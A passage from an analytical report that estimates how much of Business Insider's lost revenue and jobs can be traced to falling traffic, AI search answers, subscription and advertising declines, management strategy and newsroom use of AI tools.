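The fall in visits could explain nearly all of the missing $40 million. If the 70% of the business that Peng called traffic-sensitive had shrunk in proportion to visits, a 38% fall in visits would have reduced revenue by 27%. The match is partly luck, because the 38% compares two Septembers instead of two full years, and the company chose to give up most of its commerce income.

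Subscriptions explain little of the lost revenue. Roush (2026), in *What’s behind Business Insider’s sub decline*, relays internal figures that Status obtained and the company did not dispute:

| End of year | Paying subscribers |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 185,000 |
| 2023 | 160,000 |
| 2024 | 150,000 |
| 2025 | 135,000 |

A subscription costs at most about $155 a year, when paid monthly. So 135,000 subscribers bring in no more than about $21 million a year, and the 15,000 lost in 2025 cost the company at most $2.3 million. Half of the three-year subscriber loss came in 2023, before AI Overviews existed. The company attributed the decline to its change of editorial strategy, according to TheWrap's *Business Insider Lost 27% of Paid Subscribers Over 3 Years*.

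Advertising was a bigger problem. In January 2026 Peng showed staff that it had missed its targets in every quarter of 2025. She described two quarters of "a bit of a bumpy go" for premium advertising, which usually means campaigns sold directly to large brands. Those buyers consider the economy and the kind of audience they reach as well as the number of visits, so Google isn't necessarily to blame. Income from syndication and partnerships also fell behind in the second half of the year.

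In late 2025 the company tried to earn more from each visit. *Business Insider increases ad volume* (Roush, 2025) reports that some readers saw an ad after every second paragraph. Frequent ads can raise income quickly, but they also give people a reason not to come back.

Rising costs matter as well. Business Insider made a profit in 2018 on revenue of $100 million, and lost money in 2025 on $120 million. Inflation accounts for much of the rise in costs, but the company also expanded during several of the years in between.

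If AI answers caused about a quarter of the lost visits, and lost visits caused most of the $40 million in lost revenue, AI answers cost the company somewhat less than $10 million. At a hypothetical $100,000 per employee, that would pay for nearly 100 people. AI answers could therefore matter a great deal to the staff even if they were a minor cause of the company's decline.

The union blames management, and said in a May 2026 statement from the NewsGuild of New York that the company kept using layoffs to make up for "poor strategic decisions" made with Axel Springer's guidance. The paywall is the best evidence of such decisions. The company lost both visits and subscribers while the paywall was in place, then removed it and filled the pages with ads. P2, the new-products project that Baesler scaled back, may be another example.

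But Peng had a hard job. Darcy (2026) points out in *Business Insider's Subscriber Spiral* that producing a constant stream of articles for social networks takes different skills from breaking news on a competitive subject. A newsroom built to produce that stream would have struggled to break such news under any management.

Axel Springer's part is harder to judge. Its executives held a review with Business Insider's leaders in the summer of 2025, according to Darcy, so they knew about the problems a year before Peng left. They then gave Peng's job to Baesler, who had been advising them on strategy and investments. This suggests that they wanted to change the business as well as cut its costs, but it doesn't show how much profit they demanded or how long they would wait for it.

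### Whether AI took over employees' work

AI tools could also have eliminated jobs by doing work that employees used to do. When Peng announced in 2025 that the company was going "all-in on AI", most employees already used ChatGPT regularly. They were building collections of prompts to share with colleagues, and the company had added a generative AI search tool to its site.

The memo PPC Land reprints doesn't support the site's claim that productivity gains from AI influenced the decision to cut staff in 2025. Peng wrote that the shared prompts helped people "work faster, smarter, and better", and that AI might make shared services more efficient, but she did not connect either to the jobs she was cutting. An executive writing to a unionized newsroom might have avoided saying so. The union was suspicious enough to reply that no AI tool "should – or can" replace human beings.

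The newsroom's most direct use of AI was its December 2025 plan to publish 60 AI-generated stories in a month. That is about three per working day, which one or two people who rewrite news quickly could manage. Even several times as many stories would replace the work of only a handful of the people who have left.

In explaining the 2026 cuts, the company did not say that AI had taken over the work. That seems most plausible for the product and technology team, because AI now writes most of the new code at some other publishers. But Baesler gave other reasons for that team's cuts in the September memo, which Roush published. He mentioned an "AI-native way of working" only in December, as a plan for the remaining product and engineering staff.
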